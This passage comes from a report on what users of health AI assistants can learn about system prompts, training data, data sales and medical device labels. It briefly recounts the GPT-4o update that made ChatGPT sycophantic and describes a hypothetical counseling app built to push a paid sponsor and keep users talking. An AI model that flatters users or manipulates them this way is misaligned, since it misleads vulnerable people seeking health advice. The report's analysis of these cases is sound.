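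OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and edited the system prompt in response only late on Sunday. It says the edit reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous model. OpenAI did not publish the prompt, but even a person who had read it on Saturday would have found nothing about thumbs-up ratings. A close reader might have noticed Sunday's edit and guessed that something was wrong, but by then users had been getting bad advice for two days.

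OpenAI's other documents would not have helped users either. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so anyone who relied on it would have expected the opposite of what ChatGPT did. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update in advance and that its release notes had too little information about the changes.

Fuller notes would still have left out the most important fact, how much more sycophantic the model had become, because OpenAI had not measured it. No test required for release covered sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI could have told users that it had begun training on their ratings, which would have given a careful reader some reason to be wary when the model agreed with them. It has since added a sycophancy test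 to its release process, and it later worked with clinicians on sensitive conversations.

### Objections to publishing, and some replies

A company that has spent months refining a counseling prompt may not want competitors to copy it. This is a fair reason to withhold the exact wording of an exercise, but a weak reason to hide a sponsor. Clients need to know that Wren recommends Stillwater Plus because its maker pays for the recommendation, and the company can tell them so without revealing how it phrases a breathing exercise. Some developers evidently accept the risk of publishing far more, and xAI even released its prompts under a licence that lets others reuse them.

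Publishing can also make safety rules easier to get around. In its prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instructs Claude to give the principle behind a child safety refusal but not the cues that led to it, because these would teach people how to rephrase the request. Anthropic still publishes the prompt, and secrecy gives limited protection when outsiders extract prompts anyway. A counseling company could tell clients that Wren limits some information when it suspects a risk of self-harm, but keep the exact triggers private. An auditor could then read the full prompt and confirm that the description was accurate.

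Length is a harder problem. The Fable 5.1 prompt has about 28,000 characters, which take roughly 20 minutes to read, and much of it concerns Anthropic's products, copyright, writing style and politics. Few people will read that before asking about a headache. The readers who caught the missing line in Grok's prompts were looking for it and, unlike patients, were used to comparing versions.

New versions also appear quickly. Anthropic replaced its October 30 prompt for Opus 5 ten days later, and the most substantial addition was guidance on helping people decide how to vote. Anthropic posts each version in full, so a parent who wanted to know whether the advice on children's medicines had changed would have to compare two long texts or have software do it.

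A change log would spare people that work. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for the August 18 update to the Model Spec lists clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers, guidance on false premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A parent can read it in under a minute, but it would be more useful with an example of a reply to a teenager before and after the change.

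For Wren, a plain-language summary could fit on one screen: "Wren is software, not a counselor. It cannot diagnose you and will not discuss medicines, so ask a pharmacist or doctor about those. If you mention suicide, it will give you a crisis number, but it will not alert anyone here. It recommends Stillwater Plus because the maker pays us. When you say goodbye, it will ask another question to keep you talking." The company might well drop the last two practices rather than publish those sentences, and that would benefit even clients who never read the summary.

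## What can users learn about the training data and their own conversations?

A client who read all of Wren's system prompt would still not know what text the underlying model had learned from, or whether anyone would train a later model on her messages. Both questions concern data provenance, meaning the data's origin and the permission to use it.

### How people document a dataset

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts over fifty questions in the datasheet format. It also describes data statements, which cover a text's language variety and its speakers' demographics, and dataset nutrition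 labels, which summarise the data in numbers.

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a counseling assistant on therapy transcripts. A datasheet might show that the clients were all American students who had agreed to academic research but not to commercial use. The company would then have reason to doubt that the transcripts suited other users, such as bereaved pensioners, and the lack of consent to commercial use would be a stronger reason not to use them at all.

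In a dataset audit, an outsider examines the data directly instead of relying on its creator's description. An auditor might count how many pages came from medicines regulators and how many from shops that sell supplements. The auditor needs access to the data, or at least its exact name and version. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that comes in dated versions. Most of those that name it do not give the version, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Without the version, an auditor cannot work out which pages a model learned from.

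### Why a full account is hard to give

Datasheets work best for datasets that a small team put together. Even *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets for only three popular datasets and uses a much shorter format for the rest because resources were limited. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. If a web page averages 1,000 tokens, that is over ten billion pages, and spending one second on each would take more than 300 years.

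Software can record the address of every page, but the text on a page often comes from somewhere else. Someone may copy a paragraph about side effects from an official leaflet into a blog, and someone else may paste it into a forum with the dose changed. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) makes a similar argument about copyright, opposing a California bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data, on the grounds that this information often does not exist. Synthetic data makes text even harder to trace. OpenAI trained Astra partly on text from its own earlier models, and a sentence about warfarin in that text has no single source.

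These are good reasons for a developer not to list every document, but they don't explain why it could not name the websites it used most or estimate how much of the training text came from health agencies.

### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. They must fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and human ratings, but not the documents an assistant retrieves while it answers.

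The Commission asks developers to name the largest public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content. They must also give the dates of collection, describe the languages, and say whether they used synthetic data or data from their users. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources, and developers give the amount of text only as one of three broad ranges.

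The form requires the least detail about licensed data. A developer that paid a medical publisher for its textbooks would have to state only whether it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that the publisher already knows about the deal. That makes sense for copyright, the form's main focus, but a patient may never learn about one of the better medical sources a model could have.

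Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a January 2026 search found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On August 2, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days earlier.

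By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 training-data summaries and believed that another 46 models needed one. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models missing one, and reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, in that order. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ and a D+, and Claude Fable 5.1's got a C and a D+. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus got an A and an A+, so a much better summary is possible, at least for a developer that chose its data with disclosure in mind.

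The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, which is only loosely related to how much a patient could learn. Bria AI scored highly partly because it used only licensed data, for which the form requires little detail. Still, the AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, which the Commission explicitly asks for.

### California's AB 2013

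California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include personal information. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify a model, and *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) notes that this includes fine-tuning. A counseling company that fine-tuned a model on transcripts would therefore have to publish a summary, but a company that only writes a system prompt, like Wren's maker, may not have to.

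AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition. The courts are now considering how much detail the state can demand. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals decide what data to collect. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force.

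California says that the summaries help people compare AI systems and understand where the systems' biases and limits might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state and argues in its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that such laws let users make informed decisions. This may be true of the law as written, but the summaries that companies have published contain too little detail to compare.

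In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston finds that Anthropic's summary for California mostly repeats what everyone already knew. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston believes is at least 10,000 times too low. The company says the data may include aggregate consumer information, to the extent that such information is present in what it collected. Johnston still thinks the summary may be better than any of its peers'.

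### What two of these summaries contain about health

OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention health or medicine. Its most relevant passage lists the kinds of website OpenAI crawled, including academic and research repositories, government resources, and "community and general-interest sites". The government resources could include official drug leaflets, and the community sites could include patients' forums, but OpenAI gives no proportions.

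The woman who wanted to ask about her medicines in Spanish would learn that OpenAI reports strong coverage of English and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, which include Spanish. She would also learn that the crawl ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, and that OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of real-world knowledge work, though it doesn't name their professions.

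OpenAI's summary for California, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, has five short paragraphs. It mentions medical research once, as something OpenAI's systems help advance. In it, OpenAI confirms that some of its data may include personal information but does not explain where the models' medical knowledge came from.

### Which facts about the data would predict errors?

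The date of the newest training material is probably the most useful fact about the data for a patient, and it is also the easiest to find. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. If a regulator had lowered the maximum dose of a medicine in October 2025, Haiku 4.5 would probably give the old maximum unless it searched the web. A model with a later cutoff is less likely to make this error but still could, because in data that go back to 2013, the old dose may appear thousands of times and the new one only a handful.

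The share of clinical sources in a model's training data is of limited use on its own. A general model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.5% of them medical, would have learned from 50 billion tokens of medical text. That is 50 times as much as a "medical" model trained on 1 billion tokens, all of them medical. A high share doesn't guarantee quality either, since an outdated textbook is also a clinical source. Users could predict errors from this figure only roughly, and only if they also knew the amount, age and type of the material.

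Language coverage gives a better idea of where errors are likely. A model trained on little medical text in a language has had less chance to learn the local names of medicines or the everyday words for symptoms. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the Polish project SpeakLeash reports training its Bielik model on Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A Kashubian speaker could learn more from this than from the label "multilingual", because she could infer that the model has had some exposure to her language. But an encyclopedia is a poor source for learning how people describe chest pain.

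The same goes for the people the data describe. If most descriptions of a rash in the training data are of light skin, an assistant may be worse at recognising the rash when someone with dark skin describes it. The Commission asks for demographic details only where they are readily available, relevant and practicable to give. For Astra, OpenAI answers that it aims for "broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage" in the data, which would not alert anyone to such a gap.

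Finally, it matters who labelled and rated the training data. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence of this, because OpenAI believed that users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the model's flattery. It is harder to predict anything from knowing only that clinicians took part. Meta has promoted the health abilities of its Muse Spark model by saying that more than 1,000 physicians were involved, a figure that Healthcare Digital's *Meta's Muse Spark* repeats. But a physician might spend weeks correcting answers about drug interactions or an afternoon choosing between two replies about sleep. Patients would need to know what the physicians judged, how often they agreed, and whether the developer followed their judgement when ordinary users preferred something else.

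These predictions come from reasoning about how training works, and none gives an error rate. The clinic would still need the pharmacist's 50 questions to get one.

### Will a later model learn from this conversation?

Users who know whether their conversations may be used for training can act on it straight away, by changing a setting or by not typing something. OpenAI may train its models on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out.

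The Commission's form has two questions about users' data. In the Astra summary, OpenAI answered no to whether interactions with the model itself supplied training data, presumably because the public had not yet used Astra. It answered yes to whether interactions with its other products and services did, and named ChatGPT. A reader who stopped at the first answer could easily conclude that her chats were not used for training.

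Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include conversations that users have "explicitly permitted" it to use, as well as material from feedback and bug reports. A woman who reports a bad reply about self-harm may therefore be giving Anthropic text from that chat, even if she never agreed to training in general. *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab's review of Anthropic's EU summary for that model, criticises the company for not listing which of its services supplied user data.

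| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company train on a user's chats? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user has explicitly permitted it |
| What might a user overlook? | The opt-out is a setting she has to find | Feedback and bug reports may also supply training data |

Neither arrangement necessarily applies to other companies' apps. OpenAI's statement is about individuals who use its own products. A client of a counseling app that runs on an OpenAI model would need to know what the app company does with her messages and what its contract allows OpenAI to do with them. The EU summary might not help her, because the Commission excludes customer data from the section on user data when a company uses that data to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

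Opting out can keep future messages out of training, but it does not remove what a finished model has already learned. People can ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which is a narrower remedy than removing it from the model.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A setting that controls whether conversations are used for training doesn't necessarily control who owns them. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' data up for sale. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. In some of the chats, users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters.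 Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, which can help identify them. The buyer would also get the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged.

Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the bankruptcy court to intervene. They pointed to the company's privacy policy, which had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also objected that the deal did not limit what a buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete chats. The only bidder named at that point was a company formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI selected it. Its contract named no investors, though Character.AI later disclosed that a New York investment firm backed the bidder.

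A bankruptcy judge approved this company as lead bidder on November 24, and Character.AI set the auction for December 1, according to Constantin. Some adults may welcome a sale that includes their chats because they could otherwise lose a companion they have talked to for two years. Others told a "therapist" about a suicide attempt, and after a sale they would have to trust a company they didn't choose.

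The company could have told users at sign-up that it might sell their chats if it failed, even though it could not have named a future buyer. Its privacy policy gave the impression that this would not happen. Someone deciding whether to mention a suicide attempt would probably care more about a possible sale than about whether the training data included Common Crawl.

### What a therapist owes a client

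In the United States, licensed therapists generally have a legal and professional duty to keep what clients say confidential. The duty has exceptions, such as when a client is in serious danger, a child may be suffering abuse, or a court orders disclosure. Therapists also learn from their clients and discuss difficult cases with supervisors. But they may not sell session notes to an investor to pay off debts, and the duty to protect a practice's records continues when the practice closes or changes hands.

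An assistant does not take on a therapist's duty of confidentiality by calling itself a therapist. The company's privacy policy, its contracts and any general privacy law that applies provide most of the protection its users have, and the company can usually rewrite the privacy policy. A client who has seen a human therapist may assume the same confidentiality rules apply, particularly if the assistant is warm, remembers her history and has a system prompt that describes it as a counselor with years of experience.

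## Do medical device labels do the job better?

Discussing medicine does not by itself make an assistant a medical device. If an assistant were one, its maker would have to supply a label with instructions for use and warnings. A device maker writes the label for a stated use, such as detecting an irregular heartbeat in adults, and a regulator can act if the label is misleading. Most model cards are neither written for a stated use nor subject to that kind of enforcement.

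Suppose the woman who wanted to ask about her medicines in Spanish had a drug-interaction checker with such a label. It might read: "For adults taking up to ten medicines. Tested on 600 dangerous combinations in English and 400 in Spanish. Missed 3% in English and 9% in Spanish. Do not use for children. Speak to a pharmacist before stopping any medicine." The figures are invented, but she could read a label like this in 20 seconds and learn what she could not find in Anthropic's 200-page system card.

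### When software counts as a device

Under US law, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent largely from the maker's claims. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the agency applies this test to each function separately. A depression test could therefore be a device even if a mood diary in the same app is not.

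Most general assistants fall outside the legal definition of a medical device because their makers offer them for almost any purpose and tell users not to rely on them for diagnosis or treatment. Millions of people ask them about symptoms anyway, but that alone does not change the use the maker intends. Wellness apps usually fall outside the definition too, because in 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for the advice themselves, but that exclusion does not cover software for patients.

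Whether Wren, the invented counseling app, counts as a medical device depends largely on how the company advertises it. If the ads say Wren "helps you unwind after a hard day", it is probably a wellness app, but if they say it "treats depression", it is probably a device, even though the model and the system prompt are the same. The line in Wren's prompt that forbids diagnosis may protect the company's legal position as much as it protects clients. A company can avoid a device label by promising less, while its users keep asking the same questions. State chatbot laws and the EU's AI Act may still require the company to make some disclosures.

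### What FDA recommends

FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on January 7, 2025. The guidance is for companies preparing an application to sell a device, and it covers the device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. FDA recommends that the label say the device uses AI and describe its inputs, outputs, development and test data, performance, and limits. If patients or caregivers will use the device, FDA recommends writing the label for them.

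The draft includes an example model card about three pages long. A second example shows the card inside the summary that the public can read after FDA clears a device. FDA also wants makers to collect evidence on whether a device similarly benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages.

FDA marked the draft guidance "Not for Implementation" and asked for comments. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, since FDA guidance does not generally create enforceable duties, and a device maker could take another approach that met legal requirements. But a maker that needs FDA's permission to sell a device has a strong reason to follow the agency's advice, and AI laboratories have no such reason when they decide what to put in a system card.

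FDA clearance can also mean less than a patient might assume. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The draft notes that the older device need not use AI, as long as the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A patient who reads "FDA-cleared" may think the device was tested in a trial on people like her, when the evidence may be a comparison with an older product.

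### What makers of cleared devices disclose

The public summaries of AI devices that FDA has reviewed have large gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Fewer than half contained detailed results of the performance studies, and 1.9% linked to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy.

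A later audit, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored the summaries for 1,012 devices on 17 items and found an average of 3.3 out of 17. About 7% of the summaries identified the source of the training data, and about a quarter identified that of the test data. Scores rose by less than one point after FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

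These figures cover only the public summaries. FDA reviewers see much more, and the instructions that come with a device may include details missing from its summary, so a low score does not mean that FDA cleared the device without enough information or that it works badly. But a hospital comparing products before buying, or a patient looking one up, will usually start with the summary, and FDA review did not by itself ensure that the summary contained much information.

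### A one-page label for a sepsis alert

Researchers at Duke University designed a one-page label, similar in format to a drug label, that gives clinicians the essential facts about a machine learning model (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020, *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*). Their example describes a model that estimates a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next four hours.

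The page starts with a short summary of the model, then lists the target population, the inputs, the hospital and period that the training data came from, and the test results. The directions explain whom the model is for and how a clinician should respond to a high score, and the warnings list where not to use it. One warning is that Duke did not train or evaluate the model on patients in intensive care, so a hospital should not use it there without further evaluation.

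That warning is a good example of a fact about training that changes what a clinician does. A nurse who reads it knows not to rely on the score in intensive care. If she were given only the name of the training hospital, she would have to work that out herself.

The label should also describe the test population, because an alert's reliability depends on how common the condition is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients on a ward develop sepsis, and an alert catches 30 of them but also goes off for 120 patients who don't have it. One alert in five is right. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same alert would catch 6 and go off for about 125 others, so only about one alert in 22 would be right. A nurse who had learned to trust the alert on the first ward would trust it far too much on the second.

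Clinicians seem to want this kind of practical help. In a 2026 study based on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, the clinicians asked more for guidance on acting on a tool's output than for technical detail about the tool. Eight people are too few to show how common that preference is, and what clinicians ask for may differ from what improves their decisions. Still, the finding is consistent with the Duke label, which gives much of its space to directions and warnings.

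Such a page is much harder to write for a general assistant. The sepsis model produces one number about one condition. An assistant may explain a blood test, comment on a marriage and suggest a dose in the same conversation, and each task would need its own population, test results and warnings. A clinic could keep the label to one page by limiting the assistant to a narrow use, such as answering questions about preparing for a colonoscopy.

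### The US rule on source attributes

US rules briefly required something close to the Duke label for many of the predictive tools that hospitals use. The rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for patient records. Certification is voluntary, but some federal programmes require it. Nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, as do about three-quarters of office-based doctors.

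In January 2024 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, companies whose certified record software included a tool for predicting, say, sepsis or a patient's return to hospital had to let users see 31 facts about that tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a health care AI blog, summarises them as covering the tool's maker and funder, its intended purpose and patients, its known dangers, its training data, its validation methods and results, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. The rule also required the software companies to manage the risks of these tools.

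ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide to the rule, explains that a record-software company had to provide the attributes for any predictive tool it supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had built the tool. This dealt with a problem in the chain from developer to patient by making the company closest to the hospital get the facts from the company that knew them.

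HTI-1 did not cover consumer chatbots, so someone who asked ChatGPT about a medicine had no right to see any of the 31 attributes. Patients had no right to see them either, even when a certified tool scored their own risk, because the rule was for the software's users, mostly clinicians and hospital staff. The rule is relevant here because it was a rare national test of whether people who receive facts about an AI tool's training will use them.

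ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published the month before the requirement began, urged clinicians to tell their managers and software companies, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, on December 29, 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the attributes.

ONC made that rule final on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, notes that the office scaled back its original plan considerably. It had proposed removing 34 certification criteria (American Hospital Association, 2026) but removed 14. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule still removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duties. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not from removing the attributes alone. The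 rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### Did anyone use them?

ONC's reasons, given in its proposal in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, were partly political. In 2024 ONC had cited two of President Biden's executive orders in support of HTI-1. President Trump had since revoked both and ordered agencies to review actions taken under the one on AI. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden issued the AI order, but considered their aims closely aligned with the order's.

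The office also gave four practical reasons, the first being that clinicians make little use of the attributes. Record-software companies had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with the information. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed even one attribute. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to use a tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, by the final rule ONC had changed this reason to say that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care.

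The evidence behind this is thin. ONC's source for the lack of time was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make health record software. The requirement had begun about three months earlier. The association's members know how people use their products and could well be right, but they were paying to comply, so they had a reason to want the rule gone. In October 2026 the EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule for adopting a number of its recommendations.

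ONC did not report how often anyone viewed a source attribute. In the same proposal, it gave usage figures for a feature that merges lists of medicines from different providers. Customers of Epic, the largest record-software company, had used it to reconcile 66 million medicines, according to the real-world use reports that certified companies must publish each year. Similar reports could have included views of the source attributes if ONC had asked for them.

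TruBridge's *Real World Testing Results Report 2025* (2026) found that users at 159 primary-care facilities modified source attributes zero times over 90 days. This supports ONC less than it first appears to, because TruBridge counted changes, not views, and few clinicians would have any reason to edit a description of a tool's training data. TruBridge said it had expected little use of the editing feature. It was surprised, however, that its software also recorded no decision-support alerts based on medicines or patient demographics at those facilities, since clinicians who never see an alert have no occasion to ask what is behind it.

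ONC's second reason was that the expected benefits had not appeared. In HTI-1, it had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis tools alone, because it expected better-informed hospitals to choose more accurate ones. By December 2025, it had found no research showing that this was happening. But the attributes had been available to hospitals for less than a year, which left little time for a hospital to compare tools, replace one and collect results, and for researchers to publish a study.

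The third reason was that the rule was unfair, because it applied to makers of certified software but not to the many other companies selling AI to hospitals. ONC admitted that it had no power to regulate them all. This is a weakness, although it could also be a reason for Congress to extend the duty to those companies. Finally, ONC argued that the burden of the requirements held back innovation. Its examples were more convincing for a separate part of the rule, which required tools to support data such as the type of a patient's phone number.

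### The case for keeping them

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, answered these reasons one by one in a letter of February 27, 2026. The California Department of Justice (2026) had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they check commercial decision tools for racial bias. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the seller's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how the tool was built because the seller treated that information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this made the results fairer.

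This is good evidence that hospitals lacked the information, but weaker evidence that the attributes fixed the problem, because the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement did and the letter contains no example of a hospital that rejected a tool after reading the attributes. Bonta also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered its survey rated transparency as important, but that does not show that they read anything. It is more telling that the coalition had put its own model cards to use in 36 health systems, which suggests real demand but also that some hospitals can get cards without a federal rule.

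The letter's strongest example is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Its makers used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care had cost less, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than equally sick white patients. A hospital that read "this tool predicts cost" on a label might have thought of the problem before buying. It would still have had to analyse its own patients' records to measure the effect. Researchers exposed the bias in 2019 by analysing patient records in this way.

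Bonta argues that if clinicians find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removal. Some commenters argued that ONC had watched the wrong readers, because the cards' real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams decide whether to switch a tool on, and later compare its results with what the seller promised. A nurse who never opens the card may still work with a better alert because one of these teams read it.

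This seems to me the most persuasive objection, because ONC's evidence, such as it is, mostly concerns clinicians at the bedside.

 A committee that reads a printed copy before a purchase leaves no trace in the software's logs.

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, made a different argument, quoted in Healthcare Dive, that dropping the cards "would weaken trust in clinical AI". That would be a loss only if the trust is warranted. If a tool performs badly on a hospital's patients, weaker trust in it would be better, and a good label would help reduce that trust.

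According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC responded in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many of the tools inside record software fall outside FDA's device review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age and similar characteristics as inputs. Bonta points out that identifying these tools becomes harder when the seller no longer has to list the inputs.

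From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them. A small clinic buying a standard package may have to take what the seller offers, even though its patients are no less exposed to a bad tool.

### FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind assistants. It discusses sorting these devices by risk along two axes, assessing their competency, and using voluntary master files for the large general models that other companies build on. A discussion paper comes before draft guidance and is not binding.

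Competency is difficult to establish for a product that can answer almost anything. Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant 50 questions about drug interactions and finds no dangerous errors. An assistant that made a dangerous error on 6% of such questions would still pass this test about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 questions without a dangerous error. She would need another 300 in Spanish, and more for each additional topic. A regulator can require a company to do this testing, but a patient or a small clinic cannot.

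Master files address the problem that the company selling an assistant often doesn't know how another company trained the model. FDA already accepts such files from suppliers of materials and components. Applied to an AI model, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends FDA a confidential file, which might describe the training data, the raters, the safety tuning and the test results.
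2. A company that builds a device on the model asks the developer for permission to rely on the file.
3. The developer authorises FDA to consult the file when it reviews that company's device.
4. FDA reviews the device with both sets of information, and the company need never see the developer's secrets.

If Wren's maker wanted to sell Wren as a treatment for depression, it could not say who had rated the model's replies about suicide, because it doesn't know. FDA could get that information from a master file.

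### Telling the regulator or telling the user

Confidentiality should make developers more forthcoming. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries of their training data that contain almost nothing about health, and xAI has gone to court to avoid publishing more. A developer that wouldn't tell its rivals which medical textbooks it licensed might tell FDA. The agency also has staff who can judge the answer, and it can refuse clearance or ask for changes. The disclosure then gives a patient in crisis some protection, even if the patient never reads it.

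However, the files would be voluntary, and FDA would use them to review devices. A general assistant that is not a device could answer hundreds of millions of health questions a week without its developer filing anything. Models also change quickly. For the file to stay accurate, the developer of a cleared counseling device would need to keep the original model running or update the file when it changed models.

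Outsiders also cannot easily check what a regulator does with information it receives in private. Nonalgorithmic describes a recent example from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI companies involved without announcing it. The public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. The regulator had evidently been checking the companies, but patients whose treatment the AI had delayed could not have known.

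Some facts, such as how a developer removed duplicates from its training data, are of little use to anyone but a regulator or another expert. Others are useful mainly to the user. Even if FDA has judged a counseling device safe enough to sell, the client still has to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. For that she needs to know what the device is for, whom its maker tested it on, what it tends to get wrong, and when to call someone instead. A maker can put all of this on a label without revealing any training documents.

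Clinicians know more than patients, but they can't inspect a confidential file either. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups have asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers can best evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability. But if FDA accepts training information in confidence, it would be hard to blame a doctor for missing a weakness that only the developer and the agency could have seen.

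## Does telling people about training change their trust?

Even if a developer tells the FDA everything in confidence, a clinic still has to decide what to tell its patients about training. One reason to tell them is that it might change how much they trust the assistant. Researchers can test this by showing people the same advice, randomly varying what each person is told about the AI behind it, and comparing their trust ratings. Few such experiments have used health assistants, so some of the best evidence comes from other kinds of AI.

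People also have beliefs about training before anyone tells them about it. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, parents of children with rheumatological conditions, and young patients themselves, distrusted ChatGPT partly because they thought it could learn from unverified sources. One parent wrongly believed it was "open source".

### A chatbot that credits health professionals

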